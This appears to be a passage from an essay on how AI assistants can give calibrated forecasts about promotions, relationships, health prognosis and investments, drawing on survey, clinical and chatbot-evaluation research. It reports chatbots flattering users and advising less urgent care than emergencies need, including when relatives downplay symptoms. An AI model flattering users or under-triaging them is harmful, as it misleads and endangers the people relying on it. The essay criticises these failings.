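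Public events also produce news and data that a forecaster can search. The leading ForecastBench system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. But a search will find nothing about what Daniel's manager thinks of him. The assistant has only Daniel's account, which may be mistaken or incomplete.

AI models' forecasting skill varies even among public questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models did worse on economics than on politics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that nobody yet knows how far AI's success extends to less traditional questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something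 else does. Users often ask such questions about their own lives. Daniel, for example, might ask whether he will be promoted if he tells his manager about another job offer.

Some of the skill probably carries over. The institute points out that models are especially good at looking up data and establishing base rates, and an assistant can do that for Daniel where records exist. It should be much less confident about adjustments based on its impression of him, because none of these benchmarks measures such adjustments.

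### Hedging that commits to nothing

An assistant that hedges to avoid overconfidence can end up telling the user nothing. "Nobody can predict the future, and every workplace is different, but this could be the opportunity you've been waiting for" is true of every applicant, which makes it a Barnum statement even though it sounds modest. A hopeful reader can take "could be" as encouragement, and no outcome would prove the assistant wrong.

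You can detect such a hedge by reversing it. "You may be promoted" and "you may not be promoted" are both true of Daniel, so neither is a forecast. But "about 20%" and "about 80%" can't both be good estimates of his chance of promotion, so either one would be a forecast.

An assistant can make its uncertainty useful by telling the user what the answer depends on and by how much. It might say that Daniel's chance is about 10% if the company has one post and about 35% if it has several. These figures should agree with the original forecast. If the company has a single post in 60% of years and several in the other 40%, the overall chance is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35% = 20%. Daniel can then ask his manager how many posts there will be and learn which figure applies.

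"Fifty-fifty" can also be an empty hedge, because people often say it when they have no idea. For Daniel, it would be a strong claim because it is two and a half times the base rate. An assistant with no usable comparison group should say "I don't know" instead.

Refusing to answer doesn't prove good judgement. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis lists, though it presumably stores far less knowledge than the large models that guess more often. An assistant that replies "I can't predict the future" when the company's records are available avoids an error by withholding useful information.

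### When the user wants certainty or a better number

Daniel may reply, "Just tell me yes or no." The assistant can do that without pretending to be certain: "No, if I have to pick one, but there's about a 20% chance I'm wrong." It shouldn't just say "no", because he might then skip preparing for the interview.

He may also say that the figure seems low and that he has a good feeling about this year. The assistant should ask whether he knows something it hasn't considered. If he has learned that the company is opening four posts, the assistant should raise its estimate and say why. If he only repeats that he feels confident, it should keep the estimate at 20%. A short reply is enough: "I understand why you're hoping for more, but nothing here changes my estimate." A longer defence could mislead him. Research cited by Petridis and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more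 confident in a model's answer, whether or not it is accurate.

A user who asks again in a new conversation can get a more favorable estimate by chance. Suppose five attempts give 15%, 20%, 20%, 25% and 40%. If Daniel stops at the 40%, he has picked the most favorable answer and learned nothing new about his promotion. The average of the five, 24%, is a better summary, though all five could be wrong in the same way. When a user mentions earlier answers, the assistant should explain this and should not present its latest figure as a correction.

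Sometimes the assistant can honestly give a more encouraging forecast by covering a longer period. If Daniel applied every year and had an independent 20% chance each time, his chance of at least one promotion in three years would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But rejected applicants may have a lower chance the next time, so the assistant should look for records of how many people eventually succeeded. If it finds them, it can give Daniel the longer-term figure alongside the 20% and state the period each one covers.

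## Answering questions about relationships

Daniel's employer could count its promotions, but nobody keeps a register of couples who split up and get back together, so an assistant has to rely on surveys. Many of these are old or cover a different kind of couple from the one the user describes. Surveys give usable rates for how often exes return and how often marriages last, but much less information about what another person feels.

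### Will my ex come back?

Researchers have counted how many couples get back together in several very different groups. Medical Xpress' *New study examines on/off relationships and 'sex with an ex'* (2013) describes a survey of 792 daters and cohabiters aged 17 to 24. *Trying again*, a conference paper, uses a yearly survey of Australian households. For American marriages, Medical Xpress' *Marital separations an alternative to divorce for poor couples* (2012) reports on people who were 14 to 22 in 1979, and *Marital separation, reconciliation, and repartnering in later life* (2024) covers people who separated after age 50.

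| People who separated | Period | Share who reunited |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarried, aged 17 to 24, Toledo, Ohio | Published 2013 | About 75%, at least once |
| Had lived together, married or not, Australia | 2001–2019 | 9% |
| Married, aged 14 to 22 in 1979, United States | 1979–2008 | About 5% tried to |
| Married, separated after 50, United States | 1998–2018 | 7% of women and 11% of men, within 10 years |

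The 75% figure comes from Macmillan's *Love You, Love You Not*. Of the young adults in its Toledo sample, 44% had broken up and got back together, 15% had broken up for good and 41% had never broken up. So 44 of every 59 who had broken up, or about 75%, got back together.

The rates differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. The Toledo figure seems to include any break-up, however brief. The Australian researchers counted a couple as separated only if they reported in at least one yearly interview that they had separated and were living apart, which leaves out most couples who made up quickly. An assistant should therefore ask how long ago the couple split up and whether they had lived together before it quotes a rate.

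*Trying again* cites an American study in which a third of cohabiters and a fifth of spouses had at some point broken up with their current partner and reunited. The study covered only people who were in a relationship at the time, so it can't show how many separated couples reunite.

Researchers know less about what makes a couple more or less likely to reunite. Those who studied later-life separations expected people with less money and more shared investments to reunite more often, but the results were mixed. In the American study that began in 1979, religious background made no difference. A new partner probably matters a great deal. Within ten years of separating, 26% of the older men had moved in with someone else, more than twice as many as went back to their wives. The Australian researchers stopped following a couple once either of them was living with a new partner, so the 9% doesn't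 apply to an ex who already lives with someone else.

A reunion may not last, either. Half of the Americans who reconciled were no longer married by 2008. The assistant should ask whether the user is asking about her ex coming back or about him coming back and staying, because the second is much less likely.

### Will this relationship last?

In the same American study, 49% of the people who married had left their first marriage by 2008. Those people are now in their sixties, and couples who marry today may fare differently. PsyPost's *Psychology study reveals how divorce predictors have transformed since the 1950s* reports on American surveys from 1973 to 2017 in which the factors associated with divorce changed. An assistant should look for a newer figure from the user's country.

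That 49% also covers nearly three decades, while a worried user usually wants to know about the next year or two. If half of all marriages ended over 25 years at a constant rate, about 2.7% of the remaining marriages would end each year, so a given marriage would have about a 97% chance of surviving the year. The real rate isn't constant, and the risk is higher in the first seven years.

Known risk factors change this 2.7% figure only moderately. *Mental distress predicts divorce over 16 years* found that Norwegian couples divorced at 1.8 times the usual rate if the husband was distressed at the start, and at nearly twice the rate if the wife was. Doubling 2.7% gives about 5%. In *The Effects of Lack of Joint Goal Planning on Divorce*, which followed couples for ten years, age, length of relationship and planning together each had a correlation with divorce of 0.22 or less, so each explains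 less than 5% of the variation in whether couples divorced.

The psychologist John Gottman has claimed far better results. He recorded couples talking and scored their expressions, tone of voice and body language, according to Slate's *Can you really predict the success of a marriage in 15 minutes* (2010). In The Vindicator's *Math formula predicts who will divorce*, the mathematician James Murray, who worked with Gottman, says their predictions over four years were 94% accurate. *Predicting Which Marriages Will Fail* (Joseph, 2002), an article for Gottman's own university, told readers to forget the crystal ball and ask Gottman.

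Briggs points out in *Gladwell, Gottman, and Abraham on Predicting Divorce* that if 160 of every 1,000 couples divorce, always predicting "no divorce" is right 84% of the time. Gottman's models would beat this baseline if their 94% accuracy held up on new couples, so Briggs goes too far in concluding that they are worthless.

The more serious problem is that Gottman built his formulas after he knew which couples had divorced. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce*, by researchers in the same field, acknowledges that no study of this kind predicted outcomes before they were known. The abstract of Gottman's *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002) calls its model, which is based on 21 divorced couples, "post hoc" and puts "predict" in quotation marks.

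The Gottman Institute defends the predictions by noting that one study identified all seven couples who divorced out of 56. The institute puts the probability of doing this by luck at about 4 in a billion, which is roughly right for someone who names seven couples in advance. But someone who already knows which couples divorced, and has enough measurements of each couple, can find a formula that picks out any seven, even seven chosen at random.

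In 2001, Richard Heyman and Amy Slep fitted a formula to some of the couples in a survey and then tested it on the others, where it did clearly worse. The Institute also says that other teams have replicated some of Gottman's findings. This is a reason to think the behaviour he scored is associated with divorce, but it doesn't support the 94% figure.

Newer claims can have an even simpler flaw, which is that they rely on data from people who have already divorced. *Predicting Divorce Prospect Using Ensemble Learning* lists machine-learning studies with accuracies of 98% and 99%, several of them based on a questionnaire about marriage. In the best-known data from that questionnaire, 84 of the 170 respondents were already divorced. Telling them apart from married people by how they describe their marriages doesn't show that a model can predict divorce.

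Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020) took more care in *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*. They pooled 43 datasets on 11,196 couples, followed for 14 months on average. Both partners had answered questions about themselves, such as their age and moods, and about the relationship, such as how often they fought and how committed their partner seemed. The researchers used random forests, which average the predictions of thousands of decision trees and test each tree on people whose data wasn't used to build it.

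People's own answers about the relationship explained 45% of the differences in how satisfied they were at the time, and up to 18% at the end of the study. But no combination of answers from both partners explained more than 5% of the differences in whether satisfaction rose or fell. A user's unhappiness today therefore helps somewhat to predict her unhappiness next year, but her answers barely help to predict whether she will become more or less satisfied. The study measured satisfaction, not break-ups, and some unhappy couples stay together, so it doesn't rule out better forecasts of separation.

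Even the 45% may be partly circular. *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* (Kim, Joel and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,439 Americans a wide range of questions about their relationships and found that the answers mostly reflected one overall feeling. Someone who is happy with her partner tends to rate his trustworthiness, support and affection highly, even if she can't remember how often he hugged her that week. If a user lists ten complaints about her boyfriend, an assistant should treat them as one or two pieces of evidence.

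Mainz University's *Transition point in romantic relationships signals the beginning of their end* describes research on 11,295 people in four countries, which traced couples' satisfaction in the years before they separated. Such patterns are easier to see in hindsight. A user going through a bad patch doesn't know whether a separation lies ahead, so she can't interpret her own relationship the same way.

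### What does the other person feel?

The pooled data also show that one partner's account reveals little about the other. Everything one person reported about the relationship explained only about 15% of the differences in the other's satisfaction, even though the reports came from long questionnaires. *Does divorce make people happy*, from a campaigning institute, describes an old American survey in which three out of four unhappily married people had a spouse who was happy with the marriage. A user who feels that the love has gone may therefore be wrong about how her husband feels.

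Attraction between two people who have not met is even harder to predict. *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, by Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, reports on 350 students who attended speed-dating events in 2005 and 2007. The students first answered questions on more than a hundred traits and preferences, then each had about twelve four-minute dates and rated their desire for every person they met. The researchers split each rating into three parts: how much the student liked people in general, how much people in general liked the person being rated, and whatever was specific to the pair.

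| What the researchers predicted | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|
| How much someone desired their dates in general | 5–18% |
| How much their dates in general desired them | 18–27% |
| Desire for one particular person, from answers given beforehand | About zero |
| Desire for one particular person, from answers given after the date | 16–29% |

When predicting how attracted two particular people would be to each other, the models usually did slightly worse than if they had predicted the average for every couple. A model built on the 2005 students also failed to predict which of the 2007 students would be especially attracted to each other. The dates were short, and the students were similar in age, so a more varied group might show some matching by age or background. But an assistant has no good grounds for telling a user that she and a man from a dating app will "click".

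After the date, the best predictor of a person's desire was a feeling of chemistry, presumably that person's own. Tom is likewise the best source on what he feels. An assistant can help Maya separate what Tom has done ("he texts about once a month") from what she infers ("he misses me"), and suggest a question she could ask him. It can also offer more than one explanation, since a man may text his ex out of affection, guilt or boredom.

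### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction about a relationship may affect the outcome. If an assistant tells a user that her boyfriend will probably leave, she may stop making an effort, or leave first. If it tells a user that her ex will return, she may turn down other people for a year. If it tells her that he almost certainly won't, she may never send the message that would have led to a reunion.

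Suppose 20% of couples in a certain position would break up within a year without a forecast. Suppose also that each 10 percentage points of risk in a forecast adds 5 points to the real risk, because people who expect a break-up behave differently. If an assistant tells these couples "20%", 30% will break up, so its forecast is too low. If it says "40%", 40% will break up, which makes the forecast perfectly calibrated but doubles the number of break-ups compared with giving no forecast.

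These numbers are invented, and the real effect may be small. But calibration alone isn't enough when the user can act on the forecast, and a gloomy forecast could do real harm. In that old survey, two out of three unhappily married people who stayed together were happily married five years later. This shows that unhappiness often passes, but not that those who left should have stayed, since the people who stayed may have had better marriages to begin with.

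The assistant should present a rate as what happened to other couples, not as a verdict on this one. "About 1 in 5 couples in this position part within a year" makes it clearer that the couple can still affect the outcome than "you two have a 20% chance of failing" does. Where possible, the assistant should say what either partner could do that might change the estimate. It should also ask what the user is postponing, because a forecast with a deadline can lead people to wait until that date before they act.

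### Should I leave him?

Users ask AI assistants for both forecasts about their relationships ("Will we last?") and decisions ("Should I leave him?"). OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) says that when a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" but should help the user think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI said that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would follow soon.

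There are good reasons for this policy. The assistant has only one side of the story and lacks information about how much the user values company, children or her independence. Agreeable models also tend to make people more certain that they are in the right. And because a chatbot advises far more people than any friend could, even a slight bias towards "leave him" would push a very large number of couples the same way.

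The objection to declining to answer is that it is evasive. Kopytoff's *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023) compared chatbots to politicians who avoid difficult questions, though that article was about hate, violence and sex. PC Gamer's *OpenAI now says ChatGPT 'shouldn't give you an answer'* noted that people who want to hear "dump him" can still go to Reddit. Declining to answer isn't neutral, because a user who gets only a list of pros and cons may stay in the relationship. An assistant that has formed a view can also still convey it through the order and length of the list, which is less honest than stating it.

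OpenAI's policy seems right about the decision itself, but would be too broad if it banned all judgement. Suppose a user's boyfriend has promised for four years to stop gambling but still gambles. An assistant can say that it wouldn't expect another promise to turn out differently, and that her savings are at risk while they share an account. These are judgements about facts and likely consequences, and she still has to decide what to do. If she presses for an opinion, the assistant could say which choice it favours based on her account and what might change its view. It should first consider how the boyfriend would tell the same story. If his version would lead it to give the opposite advice, it knows too little to favour either choice.

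### A worked answer

In December, nine months after Tom moved to Leeds, Maya asks an assistant, "Will my ex come back?" The assistant first asks whether they lived together, whether either of them is seeing someone, whether she was ever afraid of him, and whether she is putting anything off because of him. Maya replies that they shared a flat for three years, Tom is single as far as she knows, and she was never afraid of him. She is about to turn down a job in Bristol in case he returns.

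The Australian couples are the closest group. Their 9% covers up to 18 years, so the rate for one year must be lower. The Americans who reunited had been apart for two years on average, which suggests that reunions are spread over several years. A guess of 5% for the next twelve months is reasonable, and the assistant should call it a guess:

"You and Tom probably won't get back together. In an Australian survey, about 9 in 100 couples who had lived together and separated later moved back in together. I'd guess the chance in the next year is about 5 in 100, but that's a rough estimate, and I don't know what Tom wants. If he's the only reason you're turning down Bristol, you'd be giving it up for a small chance."

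Maya then writes that Tom has asked to meet and talk about living together again. Nobody has measured how much this should change the estimate. If such a request were ten times as common among exes who move back within a year as among those who don't, the odds would rise from 5/95 to 50/95, which is a probability of about 34%. The assistant could say that the chance is now much higher, perhaps 1 in 3, and that Maya will learn more from the meeting than from another forecast.

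Suppose instead that Maya had answered the question about fear differently. Tom once pushed her against a wall, he used to read her messages, and he now says that he'll come back if she stops seeing her friends. He may well return, but that is no longer the most important thing to tell her. A good reply would be:

"I'm more worried about what you've described than about the odds. Pushing you and reading your messages are abuse. Are you safe right now, and could he see this conversation? You can talk this through with a domestic abuse helpline, even if you still want him back."

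Such cases are too common to ignore. In the Toledo study, half of the young adults in on-off relationships had fights that were both verbal and physical. In the old survey of unhappy spouses, 23% of those who later divorced or separated had reported violence in the marriage. The assistant shouldn't suggest that Maya meet Tom alone to clear the air, or help her write a message promising to see less of her friends. It also shouldn't simply order her to cut him off, because violence can get worse when someone leaves, and a specialist can help her plan for that risk. If she still wants to know whether he'll return, the assistant can say that he might, but that his return wouldn't be a sign that the violence had stopped.

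## Answering questions about health

Doctors and registries record diagnoses and deaths far more carefully than anyone records break-ups, so an assistant can usually find a better base rate for a question about illness than for one about an ex. It can still mislead the user by taking the rate from the wrong group of patients or by obscuring bad news with reassurance.

### What a risk calculator does

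A risk calculator uses a few facts about a person to estimate the probability that they will develop a disease within a fixed period. It adjusts a base rate, much as an assistant might for Leila's course, but with weights that researchers estimated from large numbers of patients. In 2023, the American Heart Association developed a prominent calculator, the PREVENT equations, to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease, which here means heart failure or a problem caused by clogged arteries, such as a heart attack or stroke.

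The basic version of the PREVENT equations estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease from age, sex, total and HDL ("good") cholesterol, the upper blood pressure reading, kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and use of blood pressure or cholesterol drugs (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*). The equations give a 10-year risk for people aged 30 to 79 and a 30-year risk for those aged 30 to 59.

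The developers of PREVENT fitted its equations to data from about 3.3 million Americans and tested them on another 3.3 million, according to *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention*. Follow-up in the first group averaged only 4.8 years, so the 30-year risk estimates are probably less reliable than the 10-year ones. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested PREVENT on a nationally representative American sample and found that it had better discrimination and calibration than the equations doctors had used before.

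A risk calculator works only for people like those in its data. PREVENT is meant for people without cardiovascular disease, so a man who had a heart attack last year would probably get a figure that is much too low. Leaving out a diagnosis causes the same kind of error. The average 43-year-old woman has a 10-year risk of about 1%, but a woman of that age with diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease has a risk of about 7.5%. An assistant that asks only for age and sex will give both women the 1% figure. A British user needs a calculator built on British patients, such as QRISK.

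### An 8% risk in plain words

Suppose Graham, who is 52, asks, "Am I going to have a heart attack?" He enters his test results and PREVENT gives 8%. Krishnan and colleagues calculated the ages at which an otherwise average person reaches various levels of risk. A man with average blood pressure and cholesterol who doesn't smoke, has no diabetes and takes no medication reaches 3% at 50, 5% at 57, 7.5% at 63 and 10% at 67. The assistant could tell Graham:

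"Probably not in the next ten years. Of 100 men with your results, about 8 will have a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure in that time, and 92 won't. But 8 in 100 is high for your age, and is what I'd expect for an average man of about 64. It's worth asking your doctor whether treatment would help."

The reply gives the 8 in 100 risk along with the comparison to older men, because "you have the heart of a 64-year-old" on its own would frighten him without telling him how likely anything is. It also lists the outcomes included in that risk, since they go beyond the heart attack he asked about.

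American guidelines use a 10-year risk of 7.5% as a threshold for starting some people on blood pressure drugs, so a small error in Graham's estimate could put him on the wrong side of it. The assistant should check his blood pressure first, and "a bit high, I think" is not precise enough. For an otherwise average man of 50, the estimate runs from 2.3% to 11.9% across the range of blood pressures that Krishnan and colleagues tried, but only from 2.6% to 4.1% across the range of total cholesterol.

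If a drug cut Graham's risk by a quarter (an invented figure), 6 in 100 men like him would fall ill instead of 8. Two would benefit, and the other 98 would take a daily pill that made no difference to whether they fell ill. Graham may reasonably accept or refuse the drug.

A low 10-year risk can give false comfort. An average woman of 59 has a 10-year risk between 3% and 5%, but her 30-year risk is about 20%. An assistant should give her both figures.

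### Forecasting a thousand diseases at once

Most calculators cover one disease or a few related ones. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) built Delphi-2M, a model that covers more than 1,000 diseases. They adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to work on medical histories instead of sentences. The model takes a person's diagnoses and their age at each, plus their sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. It then estimates the rates of death and every other diagnosis, and the time until the next event.

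The researchers trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research project, and validated it on 100,639 others. They then applied it unchanged to the records of 1.9 million Danes. They measured discrimination by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to someone who gets a disease than to someone of similar age and the same sex who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Delphi-2M averaged 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. It scored 0.69 on later British records and 0.67 on the Danish records.

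Those averages conceal large differences between diseases:

| Outcome | How well Delphi-2M did |
|---|---|
| Death | AUC of 0.97 as the next event |
| Cardiovascular disease, dementia | About as well as the risk scores doctors use |
| Diabetes | Worse than a single blood test, HbA1c |
| Asthma, arthrosis | Little better than age and sex |

The score for death is less remarkable than it looks, because a grave diagnosis often comes shortly before it.

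The model's predicted rates closely matched the number of cases that occurred, so it is well calibrated, but it is much less informative about one person. Shmatko and colleagues had it simulate the future health of about 63,000 people from the age of 60. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, and after 20 years fewer than 14% were. Simulations based on age and sex alone got 12 to 13% right. The researchers note that chance strongly influences the predictions and that a person's history is compatible with a range of outcomes.

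The data also have gaps. UK Biobank's volunteers are richer, better educated and more often white than the UK population, and they had to survive to middle age to join. The model also learned some patterns that come from how records are kept. It predicts a rate of septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, that is eight times as high for people with any other hospital record as for people with none, partly because some people's hospital data are missing.

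Shmatko and colleagues' model estimated that a history of digestive disease raised one participant's risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold, and the participant did develop it. But if the usual risk were 2 in 10,000 a year, a 19-fold increase would make it 38 in 10,000, and more than 99 in 100 such people would not get the cancer that year. Shmatko and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could one day get its figures from a model like theirs. That would be better than relying on the chatbot's memory, as long as the chatbot tells the user the absolute risk.

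### How long do I have?

Even doctors who know the patient find it hard to predict how long the patient will live. For a study published in 2000, Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont asked referring doctors to estimate the survival of each patient who entered a participating hospice. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports that the median of 468 estimates was 77 days, while the patients' median survival was 24 days. Only 20% of the estimates were correct to within a third, according to *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network*. A daughter who was told "about eleven weeks" and booked a flight for week six would probably have arrived after her parent had died.

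Doctors sometimes underestimate how long a patient will live. Overestimates outnumbered underestimates by thirteen to five in the review, but in one study the median estimate was 25 days and median survival was 111. An assistant therefore can't correct a doctor's estimate by cutting it to a third. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* reports on 1,833 people with advanced cancer. Doctors and nurses, predicting together, were right 62% of the time about whether a patient would live for days, weeks, or at least months. When they predicted death within a week, they were right nearly four times in five, but they predicted only a little over a third of the deaths that happened that soon.

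Cancer specialists did better when they gave a range. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked them to estimate, for 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, how long at least 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. The three estimates were well calibrated. These patients had a median survival of 12 months and were less ill than those entering hospices, so thinking about a group of similar patients may not explain all of the improvement.

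Giving only a median survival time misleads people because they take it as a deadline. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned in 1982 that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer with a median survival of eight months after diagnosis. Half of patients die within those eight months, and the other half live longer, some possibly for many years. This makes the distribution of survival times right-skewed. In *The Median Isn't the Message*, an essay first published in 1985, Gould (2013) suspected that most people would take the median to mean "I will probably be dead in eight months".

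Gould then asked which half he was likely to be in. He was young, doctors had found the disease early and he would get excellent treatment, so he expected to be in the longer-lived half. He also joined a trial of an experimental treatment, so the old figures might not apply to him. He lived another 20 years and died of a different cancer, according to The Society Pages. His reasoning was sound, but his survival doesn't prove it, because we have no essays from patients who reasoned the same way and died within eight months. He also believed that a positive attitude prolongs life, but gave no figures to support this. An assistant shouldn't repeat this belief to a patient, who may blame himself if he gets worse.

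In an invented case, Peter has an incurable cancer with a median survival of 12 months and a constant death rate. Half of the patients alive at the start of any 12-month period are alive at the end, so the share still alive after t months is (1/2)^(t/12). That gives 50% at 12 months, 25% at 24 months and 12.5% at 36 months. One patient in ten dies within about two months, and one in ten lives longer than about 40 months. If Peter is still alive after a year, he has outlived half the group, and his median survival from then is another 12 months.

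Real death rates change over time, so the assistant should use a published survival curve where it can. Such curves come from people diagnosed years ago, and treatment may have improved. If Peter wants the figures, it could say:

"About half of people with this cancer at this stage live longer than a year. Around 1 in 10 die within two months, and about 1 in 8 are alive after three years. Your doctors can tell you which of your results make a longer or shorter time more likely, and whether newer treatment changes these figures."

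Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, put 53 questions about lung cancer to five chatbots in April 2026. Five health professionals judged 91% of the answers from Google's Gemini to be safe, 79% of ChatGPT's, 77% of Copilot's, 70% of Doubao's and 62% of DeepSeek's. Only the gap between Gemini and DeepSeek was statistically significant. An answer counted as unsafe if it predicted survival as a certainty, ignored differences between patients, caused excessive fear or hopelessness, or failed to mention that AI can't replace a doctor's advice. Some of the answers judged unsafe may therefore have been accurate but lacked that disclaimer. The researchers allowed no follow-up questions, but in practice an assistant should ask a user which type of cancer they have, its stage and what treatment they are having before it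 quotes any survival rate.

### Asking how much the person wants to know

When Gould asked his doctor for the best technical literature on his disease, she replied that there was nothing really worth reading. He found the eight-month figure in a medical library about an hour after he started looking. He thought her answer humane, but it kept from him the facts that later gave him hope. Other patients would have been grateful for it. Nobody can tell which kind of patient is asking from the question alone, so the assistant should ask:

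"I can give you figures for people in a similar position, or a general idea without numbers, or we can leave that and talk about what happens next. Which would you prefer?"

The assistant should then do what the user chooses. A user who asks "Is it serious?" has not asked for a survival curve. But if Peter asks for the figures, the assistant shouldn't tell him only that one in eight patients live three years. That is true, but it leaves out the one in ten who die within two months.

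If Peter doesn't want figures on how long he may live, the assistant still shouldn't tell him that he has plenty of time. It can raise urgent decisions without giving a forecast. For example, if Peter says he will write his will next summer, it can suggest doing so this month. The assistant should take the same care when his daughter asks on his behalf. She may need the figures to plan her leave, but he may not want to hear them from her.

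### How people fare with chatbots' health advice

A model that can produce the right answer may still fail to help the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or their usual method, which was mostly an internet search.

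When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 95% of the time and chose the right action 56% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition at most about 34% of the time and chose the right action at most about 44% of the time. They were no better at choosing an action than people without a chatbot, and worse at naming a condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Some users asked leading questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

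The participants in Bean and colleagues' study weren't ill, and the models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old. Newer models do better on written tests. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those written by other doctors. These ratings don't show that the problem Bean and colleagues found has been solved, because it arose in the interaction between the model and the user.

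There is little evidence yet from real patients. In one study, doctors watched Google's chatbot take medical histories from 98 patients (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). None of the conversations met the criteria the researchers had set for stopping one as unsafe, but the doctors stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. Google's parent company paid for the study, which didn't compare the chatbot with any other way of taking a history.

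OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 52% of its responses to two clear emergencies, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. That figure covers only these two illnesses, each described with and without test results. In 128 further responses to textbook emergencies, such as stroke, it missed none.

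According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that people don't use the product this way, because users can answer follow-up questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on the same four descriptions. The models gave advice that wasn't urgent enough 17% of the time in the original multiple-choice format and 50% of the time when they answered freely. In every free-answer failure, the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring grouped with waiting up to 48 hours. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general, though telling someone in a severe asthma attack to book an appointment is still bad advice.

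Models also differ in how often their advice isn't urgent enough. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that on high-risk breathing problems, this happened in 8% of GPT-5.5's responses, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 22% of Grok 4.1's.

### What OpenAI promises

ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. In July, the company began offering a revised version to all adult users in the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) lists uses such as comparing a new test result with earlier ones and preparing for an appointment, but neither advertises forecasts nor rules them out. Whatever the product's intended use, some of the more than 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week will ask whether they are going to get worse.

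Users can let ChatGPT see their medical records, which may contain most of what a risk calculator needs but can be out of date. OpenAI warns that a drug may stay on the list after the user has stopped taking it, and PREVENT would then wrongly count the user as being on treatment. An assistant should read the inputs back to the user before it calculates a risk.

### When to send the user for help

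If a man with asthma asks, "Will this calm down by the morning?" and mentions that he has used his reliever inhaler four times without relief, the assistant should tell him to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department now, without estimating anything. It should do the same for a user who reports crushing chest pain, sudden weakness on one side of the body, or severe difficulty breathing. Even if most such episodes ended well, wrongly deciding to wait can be fatal, which is far worse than losing an evening to an unnecessary trip.

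A relative's opinion shouldn't change how urgently an assistant advises someone to seek care. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 13% of responses when friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. Irrelevant test results can also affect a model's response. A banner with a crisis line appeared all 16 times when a 27-year-old said that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but never when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message.

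### Blanket reassurance

"It's probably nothing serious, but see a doctor if you're worried" is a Barnum statement, because it sounds like a judgement about one person's symptoms but is true of most people with most symptoms. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) describes chatbots that suggested heartburn was likely benign without considering the patient's history.

Suppose 1,000 people tell an AI assistant that they have heartburn, and 20 of them actually have heart disease. If the assistant tells everyone "Probably nothing serious", it is right for 980 people but gives the other 20 the same reply. Now suppose it first asks whether the pain comes on with exercise, and 15 of the 20 and 49 of the other 980 say yes. Of the 64 who say yes, 15, or 23%, have heart disease, so the assistant should tell all 64 to get medical help promptly. Of the 936 who say no, only 5 have heart disease.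 The assistant can reassure this group and explain why, but it should still tell them which new symptoms would need attention.

An assistant that tells everyone to see a doctor will seldom miss an emergency, but its advice doesn't help anyone decide whether to go, and some users can't afford the visit. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor in 65% of its responses to cases that needed only care at home.

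## Answering questions about money

Priya has £20,000 in savings and wants to put all of it into shares in one battery company. She asks an assistant whether the investment will pay off. A flattering assistant might reply, "You see value where others hesitate, and your instincts will be rewarded." Like the favourable predictions in the MIT experiment, this reply praises her as an investor without giving any information about the shares.

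Exchanges and government agencies have recorded prices, trades and business closures for decades, so an assistant has a lot of data to work with. These records give useful rates for funds, day traders and new businesses, but only a very wide range of possible results for a single share.

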